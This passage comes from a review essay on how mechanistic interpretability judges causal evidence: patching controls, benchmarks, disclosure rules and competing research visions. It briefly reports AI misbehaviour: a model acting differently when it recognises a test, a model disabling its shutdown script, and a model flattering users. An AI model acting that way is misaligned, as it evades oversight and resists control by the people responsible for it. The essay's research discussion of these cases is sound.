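Lin and Liu make a more serious mistake in stating that Wang and colleagues "never engaged" with the possibility of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, designed their completeness criterion around an example with two parallel circuits, and reported that their own circuit failed the hardest version of the completeness test. Lin and Liu fault them for not engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised in a paper that came out a year after theirs. The audit also records no test in Wang's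 paper that could have proved the claim wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the circuit's failure on the completeness test.

Lin and Liu also write that Makelov and colleagues assumed that the subspace they patched alone caused the effect. Makelov and colleagues' paper was meant to show how this assumption can fail. It didn't correct the IOI circuit either, since it relied on Wang's analysis.

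These errors make the counts that required judgement less reliable, but they don't change the number of papers with a dedicated section. With only ten papers, recoding one entry changes a result by 10 percentage points.

### The second audit

Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers, this time from only the title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Again they recorded no section on identification assumptions in any paper. But the coders couldn't have found such a section in the main text by reading only the abstract, so this result adds almost no evidence beyond the earlier finding of 0 in 10 papers.

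Nineteen papers used a validation score as causal support under a strict rule, which settled the coders' disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 did under a permissive one. Those 19 included all six SAE papers and all three on causal abstraction, but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching have made researchers in that area more careful. The choice of papers might also explain the contrast, because a paper criticising patching is likely to separate scores from assumptions regardless of what other researchers do.

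The two coders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.56 for the type of claim in the abstract, 0.52 for tests that could prove the claim wrong, 0.43 for the use of validation scores, and 0.26 for whether the paper disclosed its assumptions. When another person recoded the papers, agreement between their disclosure labels and the settled ones was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.08.

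Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, because coders would easily recognise a clearly stated assumption. But vague coding rules or abstracts too short to settle the matter would produce the same disagreement. Lin and Liu don't offer either audit as an estimate for the whole field, and say their position rests on the logic of causal claims rather than on the counts. The audit's mistakes don't undermine the argument that validation and identification are different, but how often researchers confuse the two remains uncertain.

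### A five-part rule and its reception

Lin and Liu propose that authors should:

1. Say in the abstract whether they are claiming causation or only association.
2. Name the identification strategy behind any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
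5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

For the IOI circuit, the listed assumptions would be that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching activates no parallel pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The worst-case search by Wang et al. already casts doubt on the first. Their abstract mentions "remaining gaps in our understanding", but the rule would have required them to state which assumption was in doubt and what that meant for the claim.

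Lin and Liu answer three objections. One is that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science. They reply that the rule applies only to causal claims, so authors can describe their results in other terms. This may be hard when researchers disagree about whether "encodes" is causal, although the first requirement would at least make authors say what they mean. Another objection is that formal disclosure is premature. They reply that authors may use any causal framework, or no established one, as long as they state the assumptions behind their interventions.

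The third objection is that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, which reviewers can do only if they know how each method fails. They also acknowledge that economists, who already have such a norm, still argue about identification. Disclosing an assumption makes it easier to debate but can't show that it is true.

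The rule also doesn't cover how researchers chose and defined their variables. The LessWrong essay *your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* asks them to disclose this too.

*What's your Use Case?* (2023) had already sorted interpretability claims by Pearl's levels and proposed evaluating each type differently. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a position paper on using machine learning in science, would also let authors report which rival mechanisms their evidence does not rule out. This would suit cases like the small XOR network, where many explanations passed every test.

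Lin and Liu ask the conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add the rule to their submission checklists. None appears to have done so, and nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper. A month after the paper appeared, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) still described the field as having no widely enforced standards for auditing experiments. It cites two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly.

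### Controls for the variable itself

A proposal from September 2026 asks for an additional experiment. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that a causal claim about a variable needs a control that resembles the original test as closely as possible but carries no information about that variable. The evidence is then the difference

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

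Suppose a study claims that a model reuses a hint when it explains its answer. Copying activations from a run with hint A moves the explanation's scores by 0.50, and copying them from a run with hint B moves the scores in the same direction by 0.45. Most of the effect then comes from inserting activations from any other run, and only 0.05 depends on which hint that run included.

Eftekharizadeh put a hint before each of a set of multiple-choice questions: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. In three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, the hint raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models hardly ever mentioned the expert. This doesn't establish whether the computation behind the explanation uses the hint.

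Researchers might offer three kinds of evidence that it does, and each needs its own control:

| Evidence | Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | These components matter for any text | Equally important components of the same kind, from the same layer |
| Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign activation would | Activations from a run with a different hint, or with neutral text of the same length |
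| A direction predicts the hint, and editing it changes the explanation | The hint is readable there but unused | A direction fitted in the same way to shuffled hint labels |

All three kinds of evidence produced impressive figures, but none passed its control in the three main models. In the strongest case, a direction predicted the hint almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and editing it had a larger effect than editing a random direction with matching geometry. Many researchers would have accepted that comparison as sufficient, but a direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so at most about two fifths of it could be specific to the hint.

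The shuffled labels serve the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes, but they test an intervention. The old concern about probes therefore also applies to interventions, which were supposed to resolve it. The control is most useful when researchers measure a general change in scores. If a patch makes a model place the Colosseum in Paris, that specific answer already rules out most general disturbances as the cause, though not a dormant pathway activated by the patch.

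Passing the control isn't conclusive either. Eftekharizadeh reports that a fourth model passed on one measure, but that the real and control edits differed in size and that switching the hint also changed whether the hint agreed with the model's answer. A failed control means only that the claim is "not established", because the explanation might still depend on the hint through a route the experiment didn't test.

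## How standards are proposed and spread

Anyone can propose a control or a disclosure rule, but other researchers are free to ignore it. A test becomes normal practice when people teach it, build it into software, rank methods by it or reject papers that lack it. Mechanistic interpretability has good examples of the first three, but hardly any of papers being rejected for lacking a test.

### Guides to activation patching

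In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found "little consensus" on how to patch and measured how much the details mattered. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the numbers that represent the key words. The other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

A well-known 2022 study used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLPs. When Zhang and Nanda used noise, the effect of patching these MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out when they swapped words instead. The choice also changed which heads they found in the IOI circuit. When they measured the probability of the right name, swapping words identified one of the three name movers and neither of the two main duplicate token heads, while noise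 identified no name movers and one duplicate token head.

They suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never normally reaches. Under noise, a head that usually helps GPT-2 notice the repeated name seemed to do harm. They recommend swapping words instead of adding noise. They also recommend measuring the logit difference instead of the probability, because the probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

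Heimersheim and Nanda based their 2024 guide on experience rather than new experiments. They distinguish noising from denoising, and exploring from confirming. To explore, a researcher patches one component at a time, starting with whole layers and moving on to heads and then connections. To confirm a circuit, the researcher uses circuit isolation, replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from corrupted prompts and checking that the behaviour survives. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer these activations to zeros or averages. They don't require the circuit to be the smallest possible, and write that "we only test that this collection is sufficient".

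Some later work follows this advice. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses clean and corrupted prompts and the logit difference, and *Weight Patching* (2026) calls the clean and corrupted pair the "standard" template. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The library has built-in modes for noising and denoising, and the paper warns that patching can produce activations unfamiliar to the model, especially with zero ablation. Software like this may spread a practice to people who have never read the guides, but it can spread mistakes just as easily, as shown by the faulty ablation program that Huang audited.

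Papers don't have to follow the guides, and nobody seems to have counted how many do. Huang's own study and Li and Subramani's, both from 2026, relied mainly on zero ablation. Terminology also varies between papers. Heimersheim and Nanda use "activation patching" for copying activations from a run on another input, and recommend dropping the older name "causal tracing" because people use it in two senses. But *PatchBench* (2026) applies "activation patching" to methods such as AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, which steer a model instead of copying activations between prompts.

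### MIB and its two tracks

A benchmark puts more pressure on researchers than a guide does, because anyone who wants to be ranked has to run the prescribed test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) at ICML. They describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". Aaron Mueller had also led the 2024 review that found "little unity in the field".

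MIB's first track compares methods of finding circuits, and its second compares methods of finding a variable in a network's activations. Both use IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The team chose the first two tasks because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because researchers hadn't. Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts, so all methods are tested with the same interventions. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

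For the circuit track, the team defines faithfulness as

*f* = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

where the score is a logit difference, as Zhang and Nanda recommend. A method can raise *f* by including more of the network, so the team tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots *f* against size. They then calculate two numbers from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

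They use two numbers because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help a model do a task, while others wanted every component that affects the task, including those that hurt performance. Suppose one method's circuits have an *f* of 1 at every size, and another's have an *f* of 1.5. The first method scores 1 on CPR and 0 on CMD, and the second scores 1.5 and 0.5. The second does better on CPR because its circuits prefer the right answer more strongly, and the first does better on CMD, where lower is better, because its circuits behave like the model. Miller's team treated the IOI circuit's score of nearly 150% as a failure to match the model, so they would presumably care only about CMD.

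### Which methods did well

The best circuit-finding methods on average were forms of attribution patching. This technique estimates the effect of patching a connection without actually patching it:

estimated effect = gradient × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

If the gradient is 2 and patching would change the activation from 3 to 1, the output is estimated to fall by 4. Estimating this for every connection takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, whereas exact patching needs a separate run for each connection. The estimate is poor when the output doesn't change linearly with the activation, so a refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

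MIB also includes a small model that the team trained to contain a known IOI circuit. They used it to measure how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random ranking gives about 0.5.

| Method | CMD on the IOI task in GPT-2 (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.28 |
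| Attribution patching, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, optimal ablation | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients between inputs, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients between activations, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Exact patching ranked first in one column and last in the other. Mueller and colleagues think this may be partly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of changing many together.

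With mean or optimal ablation, attribution patching did far worse on GPT-2 than with counterfactual ablation, but slightly better on the model with a known circuit. The MIB team expected counterfactual ablation to do well on CMD because they also used it in the evaluation, so part of its advantage comes from the design of the test. Similarly, the algorithms that Miller's team re-examined scored perfectly once the ablations matched. A known circuit in one small model isn't enough to determine which ablation is best, but it shows that a lower CMD need not mean a more accurate circuit.

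One method in the comparison, information flow routes, makes no interventions and only measures how similar the activations of connected components are. It usually scored higher than random circuits and lower than attribution patching. Researchers can therefore submit circuits they found by observation to MIB, which scores all circuits using interventions.

In the second track, researchers propose where a model stores a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list of choices. The program swaps that variable between prompts and calculates interchange intervention accuracy. DAS, which trains on the proposed algorithm, did best. This is unsurprising, since DAS trains to maximise the measure the track uses, and Atticus Geiger, one of MIB's two lead authors, helped develop DAS.

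SAE features did no better than "neurons", here meaning the individual numbers in an activation. On science questions in Gemma-2, the average accuracy for the answer's position was 76% with DAS, 63% with neurons and 54% with SAE features. This counts against using SAEs to locate variables that researchers have already defined. It is weaker evidence about whether SAEs can suggest variables that nobody had thought of.

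No method did well at finding a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition, and the scores for Gemma-2 were no better than chance. The team couldn't tell whether the models lack this variable or store it in a form the methods don't detect.

### A contest without a clear winner

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a public contest in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods. Three teams entered the circuit track, and only one entered the variable track.

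In the circuit track, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), by Philipp Mondorf and colleagues, combined the scores of several existing methods and did especially well on CPR. Another team did best on CMD by resampling the training prompts and discarding connections that helped the model in some samples and hurt it in others. Arad and colleagues concluded that "there is no clear winner", because the best method seemed to depend on the metric.

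One method can produce different circuits depending on the metric. For IOI in GPT-2, integrated gradients between inputs has a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 1.85. No single set of circuits could have both scores, since the area under a curve that stays within 0.03 of 1 on average can't exceed 1.03. The method must therefore have produced one set that closely matches GPT-2's behavior and another whose preference for the right name is almost twice as strong as GPT-2's. The leaderboard can't determine which set contains "the" IOI circuit, so researchers who want a single answer have to choose between them.

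In the variable track, the entrants extended DAS with non-linear functions. On a Llama 3.1 task involving facts about cities, average accuracy for a city's country rose from 58% to 70%. But Arad and colleagues, citing the proof by Sutter and colleagues, warn that these flexible methods may find variables "that are not in the model itself". They ask for more controls before anyone treats the higher scores as discoveries. The organisers and entrants agreed on how to calculate the score, but the organisers doubted that a better score meant a better explanation.

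Some researchers have used MIB outside the contest. Arora and colleagues tested their attribution method on its circuit track and took the rival methods' scores from the original paper instead of rerunning them. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which studies how an initial number can pull a model's later estimate towards it, adopts MIB's classification of methods. It also checks first that its metric tracks this behaviour, since the choice of metric can change which circuit looks best.

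The contest is weaker evidence of wide adoption. Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov helped create MIB, organised the contest and belonged to one of the four teams, and two of the other teams shared several members. A high score also covers only part of what researchers want to know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks evaluate how well a method locates a circuit, not whether anyone has correctly explained what its parts do.

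### What three reviews recommend

Reviews show which problems their writers consider common to the field. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, the 2024 review, Mueller and colleagues said the field lacked unity partly because researchers did not say what their causal units were. One study might examine neurons, another whole layers, and a third directions found by a trained program. They recommended describing all this work in terms of mediators, the steps between a cause and its effect, and called for standard evaluations that could compare different kinds of mediator, which MIB's second track largely provides.

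*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out a research agenda more than a standard for judging research. Lan and colleagues cite its warning that unless researchers test hypotheses extensively, they leave a lot of room for subjective interpretation and have no objective way to choose between competing explanations.

Barez and colleagues come closest to a common procedure in their November 2026 survey. They define verification by the two core tests, necessity and sufficiency, and isolate a circuit by replacing the activations outside it with those from a corrupted run. But they write that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, a range for which they cite no study. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found circuits that met all three conditions, but in models trained to have very few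 connections.

The survey then proposes judging research on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of prompts on which ablating them has a meaningful effect |
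| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | The three scores defined at the start |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

In this scheme, the two core tests make up only part of one dimension. Researchers should also compare their method with simple baselines, vary the random seeds and settings, and report results on all five dimensions, including unfavourable ones.

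Several choices remain open. The formulas for necessity and sufficiency replace activations with "some reference values", so two teams could follow the procedure and still get incompatible scores. Stability has a similar problem. One of its measures divides the gap between the highest and lowest results by their average. For the IOI circuit's scores of 87% and 150%, this gives 63 ÷ 118.5, or 0.53, which suggests a rather unstable finding. But if the choice of ablation is part of the question, as Miller's team argued, the two scores are answers to different questions and should differ. The meaning of "completeness" has also changed. Wang and colleagues used it for whether a circuit and the full model respond alike when both lose the same heads, but none of the survey's completeness measures tests this.

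Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not the only correct ones, that thresholds may be arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions could require too many resources for large studies. They call the framework "a starting point for standardisation, not a final answer".

Researchers had more tools by 2026 than at the time of the 2024 review. Barez and colleagues cite MIB and three other benchmarks with causal tests, but still list missing baselines and hand-picked examples among the field's problems.

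### Grading the evidence

Another approach is to grade each claim by how much evidence supports it. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* describes one such system, modelled partly on the grading of medical evidence, and ranks well-known findings by name. The description lists no author, and it is unclear whether other researchers use the system.

| Tier | Main requirement | Example given |
|---|---|---|
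| 1. Proposed | A precise, falsifiable claim with at least one measurement | A probe or SAE feature that nobody has tested by intervention |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablation does more harm than ablating a random group of the same size | The IOI circuit as first evaluated |
| 3. Mechanistically supported | Sufficiency and specificity, with results that hold across different prompts, ablations or seeds | The circuit for choosing a later year in "greater than" prompts |
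| 4. Triangulated | Agreement between methods with different assumptions | Induction heads, as the strongest candidate |
| 5. Validated | A complete account within a stated scope, including a new prediction that came true | A small transformer trained on modular addition |

Strong evidence elsewhere can't make up for a missing requirement. If the measurements are unreliable, for instance, the claim stays in the first tier however many interventions support it. Two other verdicts are outside the ranking. "Underdetermined" means that the evidence fits several explanations about equally well, and "disconfirmed" means that it contradicts the claim. The project's example of an underdetermined case is the circuit that completes documentation for Python functions. The circuit might track which variable belongs where, or simply copy from a fixed position. An experiment could distinguish these explanations,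 but according to the project nobody has run it.

Mechanistic Validity places most published circuits in the second tier because researchers have usually shown necessity without sufficiency. This reason fits the IOI circuit poorly, since its best-known result, the 87% figure, comes from a sufficiency test. The project discounts that result because it depends on the type of ablation. The project's high grade for induction heads is also debatable. Several kinds of evidence support them, but the standard account did poorly when Redwood Research tested it with causal scrubbing. Another judge could place the same evidence in a different tier, but the system does require judges to state the main gap in the evidence.

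The rankings by Huang and by Lamsiyah and colleagues also place a single good ablation well below proof, but all three schemes set different requirements for stronger claims.

### Peer review, workshops and forums

Reviewers are well placed to enforce a standard because they can reject papers. But the two contradictory explanations that Lan and colleagues describe both passed peer review, and no conference appears to have adopted Lin and Liu's disclosure rule.

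Workshops have helped methods spread, often before the larger conferences took them up. Nanda described attribution patching in an online post in 2023. In 2024, a version for connections appeared at BlackboxNLP, and a version with integrated gradients appeared at an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability. The integrated gradients version had the best average results on MIB a year later. Workshop organisers can also set rules for participants. Teams entering the circuit track of the 2025 contest had to supply either circuits at nine sizes or importance scores from which the organisers could build them, and accept evaluation on hidden prompts.

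Some standards spread without being published at a conference. Redwood Research published causal scrubbing on the AI Alignment Forum in 2022, and Barez and colleagues now list it as one of the two popular ways to validate a causal claim. Forum comments can also improve an argument, as they did when readers questioned Miller's team about mean ablation. But someone who reads only the original paper may never find these comments. Lan and colleagues complain that useful criticism is scattered across forum posts, Discord servers and private messages, some of which may disappear.

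One proposal is a public platform where people could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of a paper at any time, alongside ordinary peer review. Researchers would gradually turn the advice that proved useful into written guidelines. One model for this is MIAME, which sets out what biologists must report about certain gene experiments so that others can interpret and repeat them. Its proposers want only minimal requirements, and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

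Their sample guidelines also show that researchers could share a rule and still leave much undecided. For studies that rely only on correlations, they advise researchers to "use ablations, activation patching, or necessity/sufficiency tests". A study could satisfy this with any one of the three, such as a single ablation.

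## Disagreement about what the evidence is for

Some researchers intervene on a network to find out how it works. Others want to control it or check that it is safe, and will accept an explanation with large gaps if it helps them do so. The two groups can disagree about whether an experiment succeeded even when they both accept its measurements.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind and Leo Gao at OpenAI set out the disagreement in separate online posts in late 2025.

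### Judging an explanation by what it can do

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on a proxy task, a concrete test on today's models that stands in for the real goal.

Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers didn't want, had fallen to 0%. But the model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, though the field had put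 far more effort into them.

Nanda's team count this audit as a success because it repaired a safety test that had stopped working, even though nobody isolated a circuit or worked out in detail how the model recognised a test. The repair assumes that subtracting the direction revealed the bad behaviour. If the direction also carried concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused that behaviour instead. Nanda's team doubt that this happened but say that researchers should check for it. An auditor with a practical goal has less of the network to explain, but still needs to know why the rate of bad behaviour went up.

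The proxy task can also test understanding. If one direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, ablating it should make the model comply. Nanda's team would accept a successful prediction like this as evidence that the explanation is correct.

An intervention can change the prompt instead of the model's activations. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it finished its work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This is causal evidence about the behaviour, but it doesn't identify the components that produced it. The team readily accept that their approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability.

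They changed course partly because of their own work on SAEs. They had spent much of 2024 making reconstructions more accurate without knowing how useful a given improvement was. They learned more from testing the prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better, and found it mostly false. They also list self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated component and make the ablation hard to interpret, among the obstacles to complete reverse-engineering.

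### Judging an explanation by what it leaves out

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper on sparse transformers, defends the older goal of fully understanding networks, speaking for himself rather than his team. He gives two reasons. A model that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims may be hard to tell from one that is only pretending to, and examining the mechanism may be the best way to distinguish them. Future models will also differ from today's, and someone who doesn't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

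Gao thinks a circuit should be "truly necessary and sufficient for explaining the behavior". He would test this with causal scrubbing, or something better, and require the model to perform as well as before. To test a feature's written explanation, he would replace the real activations with ones simulated from the explanation, and again require that performance not suffer. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of, so researchers have to use weaker tests and gradually make them harder.

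Gao's position fits the supposed agreement on two core tests better than Nanda's does, but even Gao doesn't think that passing the tests in their usual form is enough. He considers his own sparse circuits progress because they are much simpler than the IOI circuit and pass a slightly stricter isolation test. He also worries about incentives, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones.

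One commenter doubted that the goal was attainable, arguing that to be certain about even one behaviour, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might invalidate the answer, and that no one can take in that much detail. Researchers could settle for a well-supported but incomplete explanation, but the commenter saw little reason to call that work ambitious rather than pragmatic. Gao himself concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

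If a circuit kept 95% of a model's performance under causal scrubbing but had no known use, Gao would probably count it as progress. Nanda's team would ask what it lets anyone predict and why that matters for safety. They would let ambitious research continue but judge it by its results on tasks. They also say that researchers can combine the two approaches if they can show that their findings are true and important. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects this compromise, arguing that trying to improve a metric crowds out trying to understand the model, which is a claim about researchers' behavior that ablations can't test.

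### Engineering results and the sceptics

Nanda's team credit several people with arguing for pragmatism before them, including Stephen Casper of MIT. Casper argues that engineers should judge interpretability by the same results as any other way of describing or fixing a model. If better data solves a problem, they should not favor a detailed account of the neurons involved just because it is mechanistic.

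He illustrates this with an invented story about a real failure, a Google app from 2015 that labelled many photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the story, Alice finds the neurons involved and supports her explanation with five kinds of evidence. When someone edits the model based on her explanation, it starts labelling gorillas as people. Bob knows nothing about neural networks, but he notices that the training data contains few Black people, adds more, and mostly fixes the problem.

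Alice's five kinds of evidence evidently didn't include a good test of specificity, which would have measured the edit's effect on pictures of gorillas. Because the story is invented, it can show that a well-supported explanation can lead to a bad repair, but not how often this happens. One reader also objected that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in almost every respect except their promise. Holding a young technology to the standard of a mature one may lead people to abandon it too soon.

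In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recommend spending less on the field and planning as though it will fail. They compare a large model to the weather, which nobody predicts by tracking individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. An explanation that short has to omit unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

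They also think the field has a poor record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to handle one task. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

The worry about unusual cases has some support, since Miller's team found that the IOI circuit matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts. The comparison with terabytes is less convincing when a researcher wants to explain only one narrow behaviour. The record of failure also includes saliency maps, and Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distance his work from them.

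Hendrycks and Hiscott don't object to interventions, since they recommend representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach. They support it partly because models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which they take to mean that single components reveal little. But the self-repair that McGrath's team found could also explain this, even if the removed layers normally matter a good deal.

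Christopher Potts of Stanford University answered several sceptical arguments in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025). He disputes the complaint that the field has produced no improvements, saying that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. He answers people who consider AI a branch of engineering with no need for theory by saying that structural engineers need models of wind. However, he also counts informal studies of attention and of how transformers encode word order among the field's successes. He therefore defines the field as broadly as Hendrycks and Hiscott do when they list its failures, and neither list is much evidence about circuits in particular.

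On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix the problem. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour for now, and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

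He wrote this shortly before the audit of Sonnet 4.5, in which a behavioural test did fail and an intervention on activations helped. The audit is a partial answer to his complaint. But the researchers used a steering direction rather than a circuit, so it supports Nanda's case more than Gao's.

### What philosophers ask of a mechanism

Philosophers of science developed their own account of mechanistic explanation, mainly from biology and neuroscience. In this account, a scientist explains a behaviour by identifying the parts of a system, saying what each one does, and showing how their organisation produces the behaviour.

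Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. This means breaking a capacity into simpler functions, matching these to parts of the network, intervening on the parts, and working out how they fit together. For example, CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the important pixels would show that the label mattered, but not why. Other researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made such mistakes easy to explain and predict.

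Kästner and Crook want to know how the whole system is organised, because safety depends on how it will respond to inputs nobody has tried. Ablation can contribute to this, but they are asking about the whole system, so no single test would satisfy them. Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, they compare networks to organisms, but they reach the opposite conclusion about studying the parts.

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed a more specific test in 2007, called mutual manipulability. It says when a component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour:

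1. The component is part of the system that produces the behaviour.
2. Some change to the component's activity changes the behaviour.
3. Some change to the behaviour changes the component's activity.

Damage to the hippocampus, a region of the brain, impairs a person's ability to memorise a list of words, and activity there changes when the person starts memorising. Stopping the heart also ends the memorising, but starting to memorise makes little difference to the heart. The heart therefore fails the third condition and counts as a background requirement, like a car radio's battery.

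Ablation tests only the second condition. To test the third, a researcher could compare a head's activations on text with and without a repeated sequence. Interpretability researchers usually regard such recordings as descriptive or correlational, but Craver's test requires them as well as ablation.

The test also differs from the two core tests, necessity and sufficiency. It doesn't require a component to be necessary, because any change to the component that affects the output counts. GPT-2's name movers can pass because path patching them changes the output, even though ablating them has little effect. The test doesn't cover sufficiency either, because it checks whether each part belongs to the mechanism, not whether the known parts are enough.

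In Makelov's three-neuron network, the test excludes two of the neurons. Changing the dormant neuron *h*₂ alters the output, but no input changes *h*₂, so it fails the third condition. The disconnected neuron *h*₁ follows the input but has no effect on the output, so it fails the second. Of the three neurons, only *h*₃ meets both conditions, but the direction (1, 1, 0) also meets them because it follows the input through *h*₁ and affects the output through *h*₂. To exclude that direction, someone has to decide that it isn't a genuine part of the network, and the first condition doesn't specify how to decide that.

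Language models also pass the third condition too easily, since almost any change to a prompt changes almost every activation. Researchers would need prompts that differ little except in whether they produce the behaviour. Some philosophers make the more fundamental objection that a behaviour consists of what the parts do, so changing a prompt changes both together, and nobody can change the behaviour and then see whether the parts respond.

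Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for more than evidence that a component belongs to a mechanism. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. If a network adds *a* + *b* before *c*, an explanation that starts with *b* + *c* is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. The 87% faithfulness score for the IOI circuit measures only behavioural faithfulness.

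Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one ideal explanation of how it handles a given range of inputs. This may be true even when several explanations pass every available test, but researchers then couldn't tell which one was right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, and they say the field can't succeed unless this is true. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider the conjecture an unsupported assumption.

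*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls for philosophers to help clarify the field's concepts and refine its methods while the research is going on. Deciding what counts as a part, which Craver's test leaves open, seems a good place to start.

### Whether the field has a paradigm

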